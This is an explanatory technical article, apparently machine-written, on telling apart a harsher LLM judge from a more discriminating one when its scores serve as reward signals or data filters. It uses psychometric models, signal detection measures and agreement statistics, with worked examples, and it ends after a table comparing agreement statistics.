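# Harsher or More Discerning? Separating Severity from Discrimination in LLM Judges Used as Reward Signals

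## What it means for a judge to be harsh or discriminating

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade text, usually text written by another language model. The judge reads a task (the question or instruction given to the other model), the answer, and a judge prompt, which contains the grading instructions. It returns a score, for example from 1 to 10, or a verdict of correct or incorrect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, attribute the demand for judges to open-ended work such as dialogue and summarization, where human grading is expensive at scale and older automatic metrics measure quality poorly. Psychologists call a human who does the same work a rater, and they had studied raters' errors for roughly a century before LLM judges existed.

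Many judge prompts contain a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a structured set of criteria that specifies what different levels of performance look like on several dimensions, such as correctness, completeness or safety. The judge scores the answer on each criterion, and a weighted sum turns those scores into one number:

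r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the task, y the answer, cₖ the k-th criterion, s the judge's score on that criterion and wₖ the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific task, with each item marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

The number r can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded ones more likely. A short program can check a sum or run code against tests, but no such check exists for an essay or medical advice, so developers use a judge instead. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a simple version. A fixed judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer, and the researchers rescale the score to between 0 and 1. The training method,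 Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the rewards of four answers to the same task. Large laboratories also use judges to provide rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, and that the model in training now grades answers itself, with data built around rubrics.

Judges also filter training data. *LegalOne* (2026), a paper on a legal reasoning model, had a judge score each candidate example from 1 to 10 on several dimensions and threw out any example with a score below 7.

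### When the average falls

Suppose a developer edits the judge prompt to request strictness, and the average score drops from 7.5 to 4.5. The judge may now be catching flaws it used to miss, or it may just be taking three points off every score.

A small experiment shows how easily severity and discrimination can be confused. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had four models explain whether each of 400 texts was positive, neutral or negative, then had a judge (OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B) score the explanations on nine criteria. Most scores were near the top of the five-point scale. Overton then added three lines to the judge prompt, beginning with "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator." Mean scores fell for all four models on eight of the nine criteria, and the distributions widened. In a note to the post, an editor concludes that the judge was now distinguishing more sharply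 between good and mediocre work.

That may be right, but Overton had no independent grades for the explanations. The closest substitute is what he knew about the models' skill at the underlying classification, and this evidence is mixed. On coherence, the gap between Command A, the best of the four, and Gemma 3, which Overton included as a weak performer, grew from 0.05 to 0.19 points. But under the same prompt, GPT-OSS, another strong performer, fell from 4.86 to 3.63, well below Gemma 3. A model can classify well and explain itself badly, so neither change shows whether the judging improved.

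### Severity and discrimination in eight answers

A judge's severity, or harshness, is its tendency to give low scores regardless of the quality of the answer. Leniency is the opposite tendency. A judge's discrimination is how well its scores separate better answers from worse ones.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good answer outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge that scores every good answer above every bad one. Medicine uses the same measure for diagnostic tests, with diseased and healthy patients in place of good and bad answers. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* explains that discrimination is separate from calibration, which is the agreement between a predicted probability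 and how often the disease occurs.

Take eight answers, four of them good and four poor, and score them under an original judge prompt and three stricter ones.

| Judge prompt | Good answers | Poor answers | Mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7.5 | 0.81 |
| Prompt A | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Prompt B | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Prompt C | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

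Four good and four poor answers can be matched into 16 pairs of one good and one poor answer. Under the original prompt, the good answer scores higher in 11 pairs, ties in 4 and scores lower in 1. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (11 + 2)/16, or 0.81. Prompt A subtracts three points from every score, which makes the judge more severe but leaves the result of each pair, and so the AUC, unchanged. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which giving judges a strict role clearly lowered their scores on two tasks, while its effect on their rankings remained statistically uncertain.

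Prompt B has the same mean score as Prompt A, but every good answer now scores higher than every poor one. Anyone who saw only the two means would think the prompts were equivalent.

Under Prompt C the judge is harsher still and nearly useless. It gives seven of the eight answers the lowest score, so 12 of the 16 pairs are ties. This loss of distinctions at the bottom of the scale is called a floor effect. The same loss can happen at the top. In Overton's data, mean relevance was 4.99 or 5.00 out of 5 for every model under both prompts, so the relevance scores distinguished almost nothing.

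The spread of the scores is no more reliable than the mean as a measure of discrimination. If we double each original score's distance from 10, the good answers get 8, 6, 6 and 4, and the poor ones get 6, 4, 4 and 2. The mean drops to 5 and the range doubles, but the AUC is still 0.81.

The reverse distortion is scale compression, in which a judge scores answers within a narrower range than their quality warrants, so weak answers score too high and strong ones too low. Compression alone doesn't change the order of the answers. Moving each original score halfway towards 5 keeps the AUC at 0.81 if the judge can use half points. If it must round halves up to whole points, the rounding creates new ties and the AUC falls to 0.75.

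### Where the words come from

Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace the vocabulary of severity and discrimination to American personnel research of the 1920s, when employers and the army wanted to rate their people's performance numerically. Kingsbury wrote in 1922 of "high-low raters" and of raters' fear of making distinctions. Kneeland seems to have coined "lenient" in 1929, for raters whose average ratings were well above the midpoint of the scale. In 1931 Ford added "severe" for those who kept to the low end, and proposed a way to remove both tendencies from the ratings.

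Researchers agreed on the terms but not on their definitions. In articles from 1975 to 1977, Saal and colleagues found that some researchers defined leniency as a rating higher than the person's performance warranted, while others defined it as any average above the midpoint. The first definition presupposes a true level of performance that nobody can observe. The second presupposes that the average employee belongs at the midpoint, even though employers with a good hiring process try to hire people who perform better than that. When the same three psychologists asked police sergeants to rate their subordinates on two kinds of form, which form did better on leniency depended on whether they looked at the mean ratings or the skewness of the distribution.

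Their paper also contains the basic objection to inferring severity from an average. If raters give a group high marks for strength, the raters may be lenient, or the group may consist of weight lifters. An LLM judge's average is ambiguous in the same way whenever the answers change along with the prompt. A developer can remove this ambiguity by scoring the same answers under both prompts. To resolve the remaining ambiguity between Prompt A and Prompt B, a developer needs to know which answers are good.

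Researchers in this older literature mostly wrote about a lack of discrimination, which they called "restriction of range". Saal and colleagues distinguished it from central tendency, the habit of clustering ratings around the midpoint, because ratings can cluster anywhere on a scale, including at the severe end. Researchers usually measured it by the standard deviation of the ratings. This measure flags Prompt C, but it would also give a good score to a rater who scattered marks at random.

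### Better by what reference?

Unlike the eight answers, real answers do not come with labels, so a claim that a prompt has made a judge more discriminating cannot be tested without a reference for quality. Researchers often skip this step. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a recent analysis of text-generation papers, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

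Human scores are the usual reference, but they also contain errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 people rate the sentiment of each sentence in one set and 15 people rate the toxicity of each sentence in another. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. Averaging over many raters cancels much of this disagreement, but not a bias that the raters share. Saal and colleagues quote several earlier researchers who say that high agreement among raters does not make their ratings valid.

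Errors in the reference make a judge's discrimination look worse than it is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared LLM judges with pairs of trained raters on four sets of English school essays. The best judge on each set correlated with one of the raters at between 0.51 and 0.69, but the two raters correlated with each other at only 0.62 to 0.77.

They can also make scale compression appear where none exists. On Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1000, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect judge, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a rater marked too low by accident, and a second score for those would tend to be higher (regression to the mean). Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test on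 the English essays, using one rater's scores to sort them by quality and the other's to measure the judges' deviation. Compression remained on two of the four sets, vanished on the third and reversed on the fourth. The effect is therefore real on some material, but the Brazilian figures are best read as an upper limit.

### Absolute and comparative uses

How much severity matters depends on how the score is used. Comparative uses need only the order of the answers. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the best one gets the same result from the original prompt and from Prompt A. Even Prompt C would pick a good answer from the full set of eight, though it does no better than chance between any two of the other seven. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's absolute scores changed dramatically when it scored criteria one at a time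 instead of all together, but its ranking of the models remained stable.

This protection holds only if the same judge scores every answer in the comparison under the same prompt. Feuer and colleagues warn that numeric scores tend to transfer unreliably between judges without calibration. GRPO training is partly comparative because it compares answers to the same task, but the distances between rewards can matter as well as their order.

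Other uses, such as a pass mark, a cutoff for training data, or a chart of scores over time, depend on absolute scores. With a pass mark of 5, the original prompt passes all eight answers, Prompt A passes three good answers and one poor one, Prompt B passes exactly the four good ones, and Prompt C passes none. Prompt A is a clear improvement on the original for this filter, but it doesn't make the judge any better at telling good answers from poor ones. The developer could have selected the same four answers by keeping the original prompt and raising the pass mark to 8.

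*Bagpiper* (2026), a paper on an audio model, reports this dependence in a check of its data filter. The filter kept every example whose average score over five criteria was above 3. With one judge, it kept about 75% of the pool. With GPT-OSS-120B, which had also given high scores in Overton's first run, the scores clustered near the top of the scale and every example passed, so a cutoff of 3 can't be interpreted without knowing which judge gave the scores.

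A judge's severity matters to students when its scores decide who passes. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays and applied it to the scores of the most severe of the cheaper judges. Of all the essays, 56% passed by the human score but failed by the judge's. Correcting the judge by its average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut that share to 10%, but the share that failed by the human score and passed by the judge's rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, some perhaps because of errors in the human scores, and a larger or smaller correction would have reduced one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

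## Statistical models that estimate severity and discrimination separately

In the example of eight answers, labels showed which prompt was only harsher and which was better. A developer often has no labels, only a table of scores with a row for each answer and a column for each judge or judge prompt. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and other traits, have built statistical models that estimate the characteristics of judges from such a table. The best-known model estimates the severity of each rater or judge but assumes that all of them discriminate equally well. Later models drop that assumption, but they need more data and their results must be interpreted more carefully.

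### The many-facet Rasch model

The mathematician Georg Rasch began with ordinary test questions, which a person gets right or wrong. In his model of 1960, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

If P is the probability of a right answer, the odds are P / (1 − P), and the logarithm of the odds is measured in logits. A difference of 0 logits means a 50% chance of a right answer, 1 logit means 73%, 2 logits mean 88%, and −1 logit means 27%.

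When somebody has to grade the work, the result also depends on the grader. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) therefore added a term for the rater's severity, and further terms for the steps of the rating scale. Applied to an LLM judge, their many-facet Rasch model is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − D − S − Tₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives the answer a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gives a score of k − 1. θ is the latent quality of the answer. D is the difficulty of the criterion. For example, a high score for completeness may be harder to get than one for grammar. S is the judge's severity, and Tₖ is the category threshold, the extra difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k.

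Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5 logits, the criterion a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from 3 to 4 a threshold of 0.5. For a judge with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 0.5. If this judge gives the answer either a 3 or a 4, it gives a 4 in 62% of cases. For a judge that is one logit more severe, the right-hand side is −0.5, and it gives a 4 in 38% of such cases. The extra severity lowers the right-hand side by one logit for every answer, criterion and step of the scale.

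Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen trained raters scored 287 candidates, and the raters' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, which was enough to distort the results. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33, but the first had harsher raters, and after the adjustment for severity their estimated abilities were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits.

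The model also deals with Saal and colleagues' weight lifters, whose high marks for strength may be deserved. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Thomas Eckes, analyzes a German language test in which 18 raters scored essays by 307 learners on a scale from 2 to 5. Two raters gave nearly the same average score, 3.48 and 3.45, but the model estimated that the second was 2.85 logits more severe, because this rater had received much better essays. Eckes also calculated their "fair averages", the average scores they would have given to essays of average quality, which were 3.94 and 3.15.

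### Overlap and the zero point

The model can make such adjustments only if the scores connect the raters to one another. Linacre and colleagues describe a panel in which one rater scores everyone's first task and another scores everyone's second. If the second set of scores is lower, the task may have been harder or the rater more severe, and no calculation can determine which. In the histotechnology examination, only one rater scored each piece of work, but the organizers rotated the raters so that three of them scored each candidate and every rater scored work from all 15 tasks. In the German test, two raters scored each essay, and an additional rater linked the whole panel by scoring two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles.

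With LLM judges, a developer can easily get overlapping scores by running every prompt on every answer. Running both prompts on only some of the answers still connects the two sets of scores. Niu, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that too few such connections, or a poor fit between the model and the scores, can invalidate the adjustment for severity.

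The formula also does not determine the zero point of the scale, because adding one logit to the quality of every answer and one to the severity of every judge changes none of the probabilities. Analysts have to fix the zero by convention. Eckes set the average severity of the raters, the average difficulty of the criteria and the sum of the thresholds to 0, and did not constrain the quality of the essays.

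Under this convention, severity is relative to the panel. If a developer compares ten judge prompts that are all harsh by human standards, their average severity is still 0. Measuring them against an outside standard requires an anchor. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine language models use ten questions about hate speech to rate social media comments that thousands of people had already rated. It fixed each comment's score and each question's difficulty at the values from the human ratings and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds from the new data, so a severity of 0 meant the same thing for the language models as for people.

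### Equal discrimination and misfit

In the many-facet Rasch model, one logit of quality raises the log-odds of the higher score by one logit for every judge. Uto and Ueno point out in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* that this assumes all raters are equally consistent. The model has no term for how well a judge separates good from bad, so a judge that does this better than the others can show up only as misfit, a gap between its actual scores and the ones the model predicts.

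Analysts measure misfit with two statistics. For each score x, the model gives an expected score e and a variance w, which measures how much the score should vary around e by chance.

outfit = the average of (x − e)² / w

infit = the sum of (x − e)² divided by the sum of w

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Values are above 1 when a judge is noisy, meaning its scores stray further from the expected ones than chance allows, and below 1 when its scores stay unusually close to the expected ones. Outfit is more sensitive to isolated unexpected scores. When an answer is so good that a high score is nearly certain, w is tiny, so a single low score can raise outfit sharply while barely changing infit. Eckes cites a common rule of thumb that accepts values between 0.5 and 1.5, and a stricter one that accepts 0.7 to 1.3.

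These statistics can miss large differences in discrimination. Suppose a pass/fail judge grades answers that all lie one logit above or below its threshold. The standard model predicts that it will pass 73% of the better answers and 27% of the worse ones. A judge that responds twice as steeply to quality as the model assumes would pass 88% and 12%, and its infit and outfit would both be about 0.65. A judge that responds half as steeply as the model assumes would pass 62% and 38%, and both values would be about 1.26. Both judges are acceptable under the looser rule, although the first is four times as sensitive to quality as the second.

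A low value is also ambiguous. It can come from good discrimination, but Eckes says it typically indicates muted ratings, such as those of a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. Among the histotechnology raters, seven of the eight most severe had fit values below 1, while the four most lenient had values between 1.22 and 1.33. Most of this misfit came from severe raters giving many 2s and lenient raters many 3s on the scale from 0 to 3, though it could have been mistaken for better discrimination by the severe raters. When Linacre and colleagues gave each rater a separate set of thresholds, the most severe rater's value rose from 0.85 to 1.01 and the most lenient rater's fell from 1.27 to 1.05.

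Followers of Rasch know that the assumption of equal discrimination is strict. They keep it because, if it holds, the difference in severity between two raters is the same for weak work as for strong work and doesn't depend on which work they happened to score. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in this tradition treat misfit as information about the raters or the questions and don't change the model. That is sensible for building a fair examination, but a developer who mainly wants to know whether a new prompt made the judge more discriminating has to rely on a secondary statistic.

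### Letting discrimination vary

The graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, has a separate term for discrimination. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used it to study how small changes of wording affect LLM judges. For each judge prompt,

P(score at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

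The threshold bₖ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or more. A five-point scale has four such thresholds, b₂ to b₅, since every answer scores at least 1. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises as quality passes the threshold. Choi and colleagues estimated a and the thresholds separately for each version of the prompt, but kept each answer's quality, θ, the same across versions.

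The next table shows what different changes to a judge would do to the chance of a score of at least 4.

| Change to the judge | a | b₄ | Strong answer (θ = 1) | Weak answer (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| More severe | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12% |
| More discriminating | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |

If only severity increases, all the thresholds rise by the same amount and a stays the same. If discrimination improves, a rises. Either change cuts the weak answer's chance of a high score from 27% to 12%, so a developer who looked only at weak answers would see the same improvement in both cases. But the strong answer's chance falls to 50% when severity increases and rises to 88% when discrimination improves.

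The table also shows that the more discriminating judge is stricter than the original judge with the weak answer and more generous with the strong one. When judges differ in discrimination, which one is more severe may depend on the quality of the answer, a problem that researchers in the Rasch tradition want to avoid.

Thresholds can also move separately. If only b₅ rises, the judge has become stricter about giving top marks but not other scores. If the lower thresholds fall and the upper ones rise, scores cluster in the middle of the scale, which is one form of scale compression.

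Scores can become less useful even when a stays constant. If b₄ rises from 0 to 4 while a stays at 1, the strong answer's chance of a 4 drops to 5% and the weak answer's to 1%, so the gap between them shrinks from 46 percentage points to 4. If the other thresholds rise as far, nearly every answer gets the lowest score. In the graded response model, severity alone can therefore produce the floor effect seen with Prompt C.

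Uto and Ueno kept the form of the many-facet Rasch model and added the missing term. In their generalized model,

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = a · a′ · (θ − D − S − Tₖ)

where a is the rater's discrimination, which they call consistency, and a′ is the discrimination of the task. Each rater also has a separate set of thresholds. If every a and a′ equals 1 and all raters share the same thresholds, the formula turns back into the standard model.

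They tried it on essays by 34 university students, who had graded one another's work. Ten more students graded the same essays under special instructions. Two were told to grade strictly to lower the average, and the model estimated their severities at 0.77 and 0.81, higher than any of the 34 students'. A third was told to grade leniently, and the model estimated that student's severity at −0.67, lower than any of the 34. So the model recovered the severity that the researchers had asked for.

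The discrimination estimates are harder to interpret. They were 0.72 and 0.43 for the two strict graders and 1.56 for the lenient one. Strictness may have made the grading less consistent, or the three students may have differed from the start. It is unclear which, because none of them also graded under ordinary instructions. Another three students had to grade each essay after reading it for no more than 15 seconds. The researchers expected them to be inconsistent, but their estimates were 1.16 to 1.34.

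Some of this may be estimation error. In simulations, Uto and Ueno's estimates of a rater's discrimination typically missed the true value by 0.3 to 0.4 with 30 examinees and by 0.1 to 0.3 with 100. Those errors are large given that 31 of the 34 students had estimates between 0.7 and 1.8. A modest rise in a is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination when a developer has tested a prompt on only a few dozen answers.

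### What a high discrimination can mean

Even with plenty of data, a is meaningful only relative to a scale of quality, and that scale is arbitrary. If we double every θ and every threshold and halve every a, the graded response model predicts the same scores. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the standard deviation of the qualities to 1. Papers also differ in their formulas. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* multiplies the terms inside the Rasch formula by 1.7, a constant that brings the logistic curve close to the normal one. Uto and Ueno's printed formula lacks this constant, but their published code includes it. Values of a from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

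Within one study, the discriminations (a) of two prompts can be compared if both refer to the same latent quality (θ). But a developer who has only one score per answer from an old prompt and one from a new prompt can't tell which prompt discriminates better. The two sets of scores give a single correlation, which isn't enough to estimate two unknown discriminations. If that correlation is 0.48, the old prompt's scores could correlate with latent quality at 0.6 and the new prompt's at 0.8, or the other way round. A third source of scores, such as human grades or a different judge, resolves this ambiguity.

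Adding more prompts for the same judge also resolves it mathematically, but then θ is whatever those prompts have in common. If four prompts all lead a judge to reward long answers, the estimated "quality" will be partly length, and the prompt whose scores track length most closely will get a high a. A fifth prompt that removes this bias will produce scores that agree less with the rest, so its a will be lower. A high a shows that a judge responds consistently to something, which may or may not be quality, depending on where θ comes from. This is the best reason to tie θ to an anchor set, a fixed set of answers with trusted scores.

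Unused scores cause a different problem. Choi and colleagues describe two judges with the same five-point scale. One uses all five scores, while the other gives only 3, 4 and 5. The data yield four thresholds for the first judge but only two for the second, and they don't show how the second judge would score an answer bad enough to deserve a 1. Choi and colleagues concluded that a and b are unsafe for comparing judges that use the scale differently, and compared the estimates of θ instead. A strict prompt is very likely to leave scores unused, because it may stop the judge from ever giving the top score.

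Rarely used scores cause a similar but smaller problem. Of the 4,305 scores in the histotechnology examination, only 131 were 0s. Linacre and colleagues therefore defined each rater's severity at the step from 2 to 3, where they had thousands of scores, so that the few 0s could not affect it.

The models also differ in whether they can reveal that a scale is working badly. The graded response model forces its thresholds into ascending order. Rasch thresholds compare only neighbouring scores and can come out in any order. When they are out of order, at least one score is never the most likely at any level of quality. Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds on their questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, although the language models agreed well with one another on most questions.

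### Models with an ideal score

The many-facet model also wrongly treats several raters' scores of the same piece of work as independent evidence about the person who did it. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) point out in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* that, with enough raters, the model's estimate of a student's ability appears arbitrarily precise, even if the student has answered only a few questions. Similarly, a developer who runs ten judge prompts on the same 50 answers learns a lot about those answers, but doesn't have 500 answers' worth of evidence about the model that wrote them.

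The hierarchical rater model therefore has two stages. The student's ability and the difficulty of the question first determine an ideal score ξ, the score that a perfectly accurate and unbiased rater would give. Each real rater then gives a score k with a probability proportional to

exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ²)

Here φ is the rater's bias and ψ is the rater's variability. A negative φ means the rater is severe, which is the opposite of the Rasch model's sign convention.

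If an answer's ideal score is 3 on a five-point scale, a rater with φ = 0 and ψ = 0.5 gives it a 3 in 79% of cases. If φ changes to −1, the rater gives it a 2 in 79% of cases, so only severity has changed. If φ stays at 0 and ψ rises to 1, the rater still gives a 3 more often than any other score, but only in 40% of cases, and the other ratings are spread above and below 3. A low ψ therefore has much the same effect as a high a.

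Patz and colleagues tested both models on simulated data in which three raters scored five answers by each of 500 students. The true variance of the students' abilities was 4. The many-facet model estimated it at 3.32, with a 95% interval from 2.82 to 3.89 that excluded the true value. The hierarchical model estimated it at 4.25, with a wider interval, from 3.12 to 5.40, that included it. The test favoured the hierarchical model because the researchers had used it to generate the data, but the results do show that the simpler many-facet model can understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

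The hierarchical model has many unknowns to estimate. According to Uto and Ueno's *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* (2018), the many-facet model has I + K + R + J − 2 parameters for I tasks, K possible scores, R raters and J examinees, while the hierarchical model has I(K − 1 + J) + 2R + J. With 5 tasks, 5 scores, 10 raters and 100 examinees, the many-facet model has 118 parameters and the hierarchical model has 640, mainly because the hierarchical model estimates an ideal score for each of the 500 answers.

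DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model*, replaced the bell-shaped formula for the rater with one from signal detection theory. In this version, a rater forms an impression of each answer that is stronger, on average, for answers with a higher ideal score. The rater then turns impressions into scores using a series of cutoffs. The rater's discrimination is d, the distance between the average impressions for neighbouring ideal scores. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes it as the capability to detect the latent categories. The cutoffs determine the rater's severity, and a harsher rater has higher cutoffs.

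The simplest version uses one d for the whole scale. DeCarlo and Zhou (2020), in *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring*, relaxed this restriction because a rater may not discriminate equally well between all levels. The same could easily be true of an LLM judge, which might spot a disastrous answer at once but fail to tell a good answer from an excellent one.

### Pass or fail: d′ and c

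Signal detection theory is simplest for judges that give only a verdict, as many do. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that the answer is good. This evidence follows one bell curve for bad answers and another, with the same spread but a higher average, for good answers. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′. The judge passes an answer if the evidence exceeds a cutoff c, called the criterion (unrelated to the criteria in a rubric). By convention, c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive c means a severe judge and a negative c means a lenient one.

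The two curves then have means of d′/2 for good answers and −d′/2 for bad ones. H is the share of good answers that pass, F is the share of bad answers that pass, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

If z is the inverse of Φ, then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first isolates sensitivity, and adding the two isolates the criterion:

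d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when language models act. Their H is the rate at which the model acts when the situation calls for action, and their F is the rate at which it acts when the situation does not.

Now take a judge with d′ = 1.5 and change only its criterion. The last row shows a real improvement for comparison.

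| Judge prompt | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 41% | 1.5 | −0.53 |
| Balanced | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Strict | 60% | 11% | 1.5 | +0.50 |
| More discriminating | 90% | 11% | 2.5 | −0.03 |

The first prompt is neutrally worded, but its criterion is lenient. Switching to the strict prompt makes the judge harsher but no better at telling good answers from bad. It passes 11% of bad answers instead of 41%, but rejects 40% of good ones instead of 10%. If half of the answers are good, the share of good answers among those that pass rises from 69% to 85%, while the judge gets about 75% of all verdicts right under either prompt. A developer who cares mainly about keeping bad answers out may still be right to prefer the strict prompt. The more discriminating judge matches the strict prompt's low rate of false passes and still passes 90%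 of good answers.

These formulas fail when a strict prompt leads a judge to pass none of the bad answers in a test, because F is then 0 and z(F) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add half a pass to each count and one answer to each total. With no false passes, this makes z(F) equal to −2.33 for 50 bad answers and −3.09 for 500. The number of answers in the test alone can therefore shift d′ by about three quarters of a point, so a very high d′ from a small test is unreliable.

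### The ROC curve and the equal-variance assumption

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every combination of H and F that a judge can reach by moving its criterion. F is on the horizontal axis and H is on the vertical axis. The neutral, balanced and strict prompts in the table are three points on one curve. The more discriminating prompt lies on another curve, closer to the top left corner, where all good answers pass and all bad ones fail. Under the assumptions above, the area under the curve (AUC) equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.86 when d′ is 1.5 and 0.96 when d′ is 2.5.

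All of this assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for good and bad answers. Testing that assumption requires several points on the curve, because any single pair of pass rates fits some combination of d′ and c. If we plot z(H) against z(F), equal spreads produce a straight line with a slope of 1. If the evidence varies more for good answers than for bad ones, the slope is below 1. When a judge gives scores from 1 to 10, an analyst can get these points without running the judge again, by treating each score from 2 to 10 as a pass mark and working out H and F for each. A judge that gives only verdicts provides one point per prompt.

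The assumption of equal spreads fails badly in at least one related setting. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small language models answer factual questions and measured how well the probability each model gave its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature, and it was often around 0.6 for the two models trained to follow instructions. These models were not judging other models' answers, so the result may not apply to LLM judges, but it gives no reason to assume equal spreads.

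A slope of 0.6 can make a harsher judge look like a better one. Suppose the neutral prompt again passes 90% of good answers and 41% of bad ones, and the judge then raises its criterion until only 11% of bad answers pass. With a slope of 0.6, it still passes 75% of the good ones. The standard formula then gives a d′ of 1.9, up from 1.5, although the judge's ability to separate good from bad has not changed. If the slope were above 1, stricter judging would look worse than it is. To avoid this error, an analyst can compare whole ROC curves or use the related measure d_a, which divides the distance between the averages by the root mean square of the two standard deviations.

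A judge's measured severity depends on how severity is defined. The criterion c measures the cutoff in units of the judge's own noise, while the threshold b in the graded response model measures it in units of quality. For verdicts, b is roughly c divided by d′. A prompt that raises d′ from 1.5 to 2.5 and leaves c at 0.5 therefore lowers b by 40%, making the judge more lenient on the quality scale even though c is unchanged. Dong and colleagues found this relationship when they asked language models whether using a certain tool was wise in a described situation, and calculated by rule how much the tool would help. Across models, the amount of help at which a model was equally likely to say yes or no had a correlation of 0.999 with c/d′.

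They also warn that c depends on the test examples, because its zero lies midway between the good and bad answers the researcher chose. Suppose the strict judge is tested with subtler bad answers, whose average evidence lies halfway between that of the old bad answers and that of the good ones. The judge still passes 60% of the good answers but now passes 31% of the bad ones. Its d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and its c from 0.50 to 0.13, although neither the judge nor its prompt has changed.

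## What agreement statistics reveal, and how to test a prompt change

Instead of fitting a measurement model, many developers compare the judge's scores with human scores and report an agreement statistic, such as a correlation or a kappa. Niu and colleagues divide these statistics into consistency measures, which reflect whether two raters ranked the work in the same order, and consensus measures, which reflect whether they gave the same scores. They warn that neither kind can identify a difference in severity. Such a difference affects consensus measures, but a low value can come from a severe judge, a lenient judge or an erratic one.

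### Five answers, three judges

Suppose human raters give five answers the scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The table compares these reference scores with the scores of three judges. The harsh judge takes two points off every answer. The erratic judge has the right average but puts two pairs of neighbouring answers in the wrong order. The constant judge gives every answer a 6.

| Statistic | Harsh (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) | Erratic (5, 4, 6, 8, 7) | Constant (6, 6, 6, 6, 6) |
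|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.80 | undefined |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.80 | undefined |
| Consistency ICC | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0 |

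The first four statistics favour the harsh judge and the other five favour the erratic one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the judge orders correctly, with ties counted as half. It extends the AUC to references with more than two levels.

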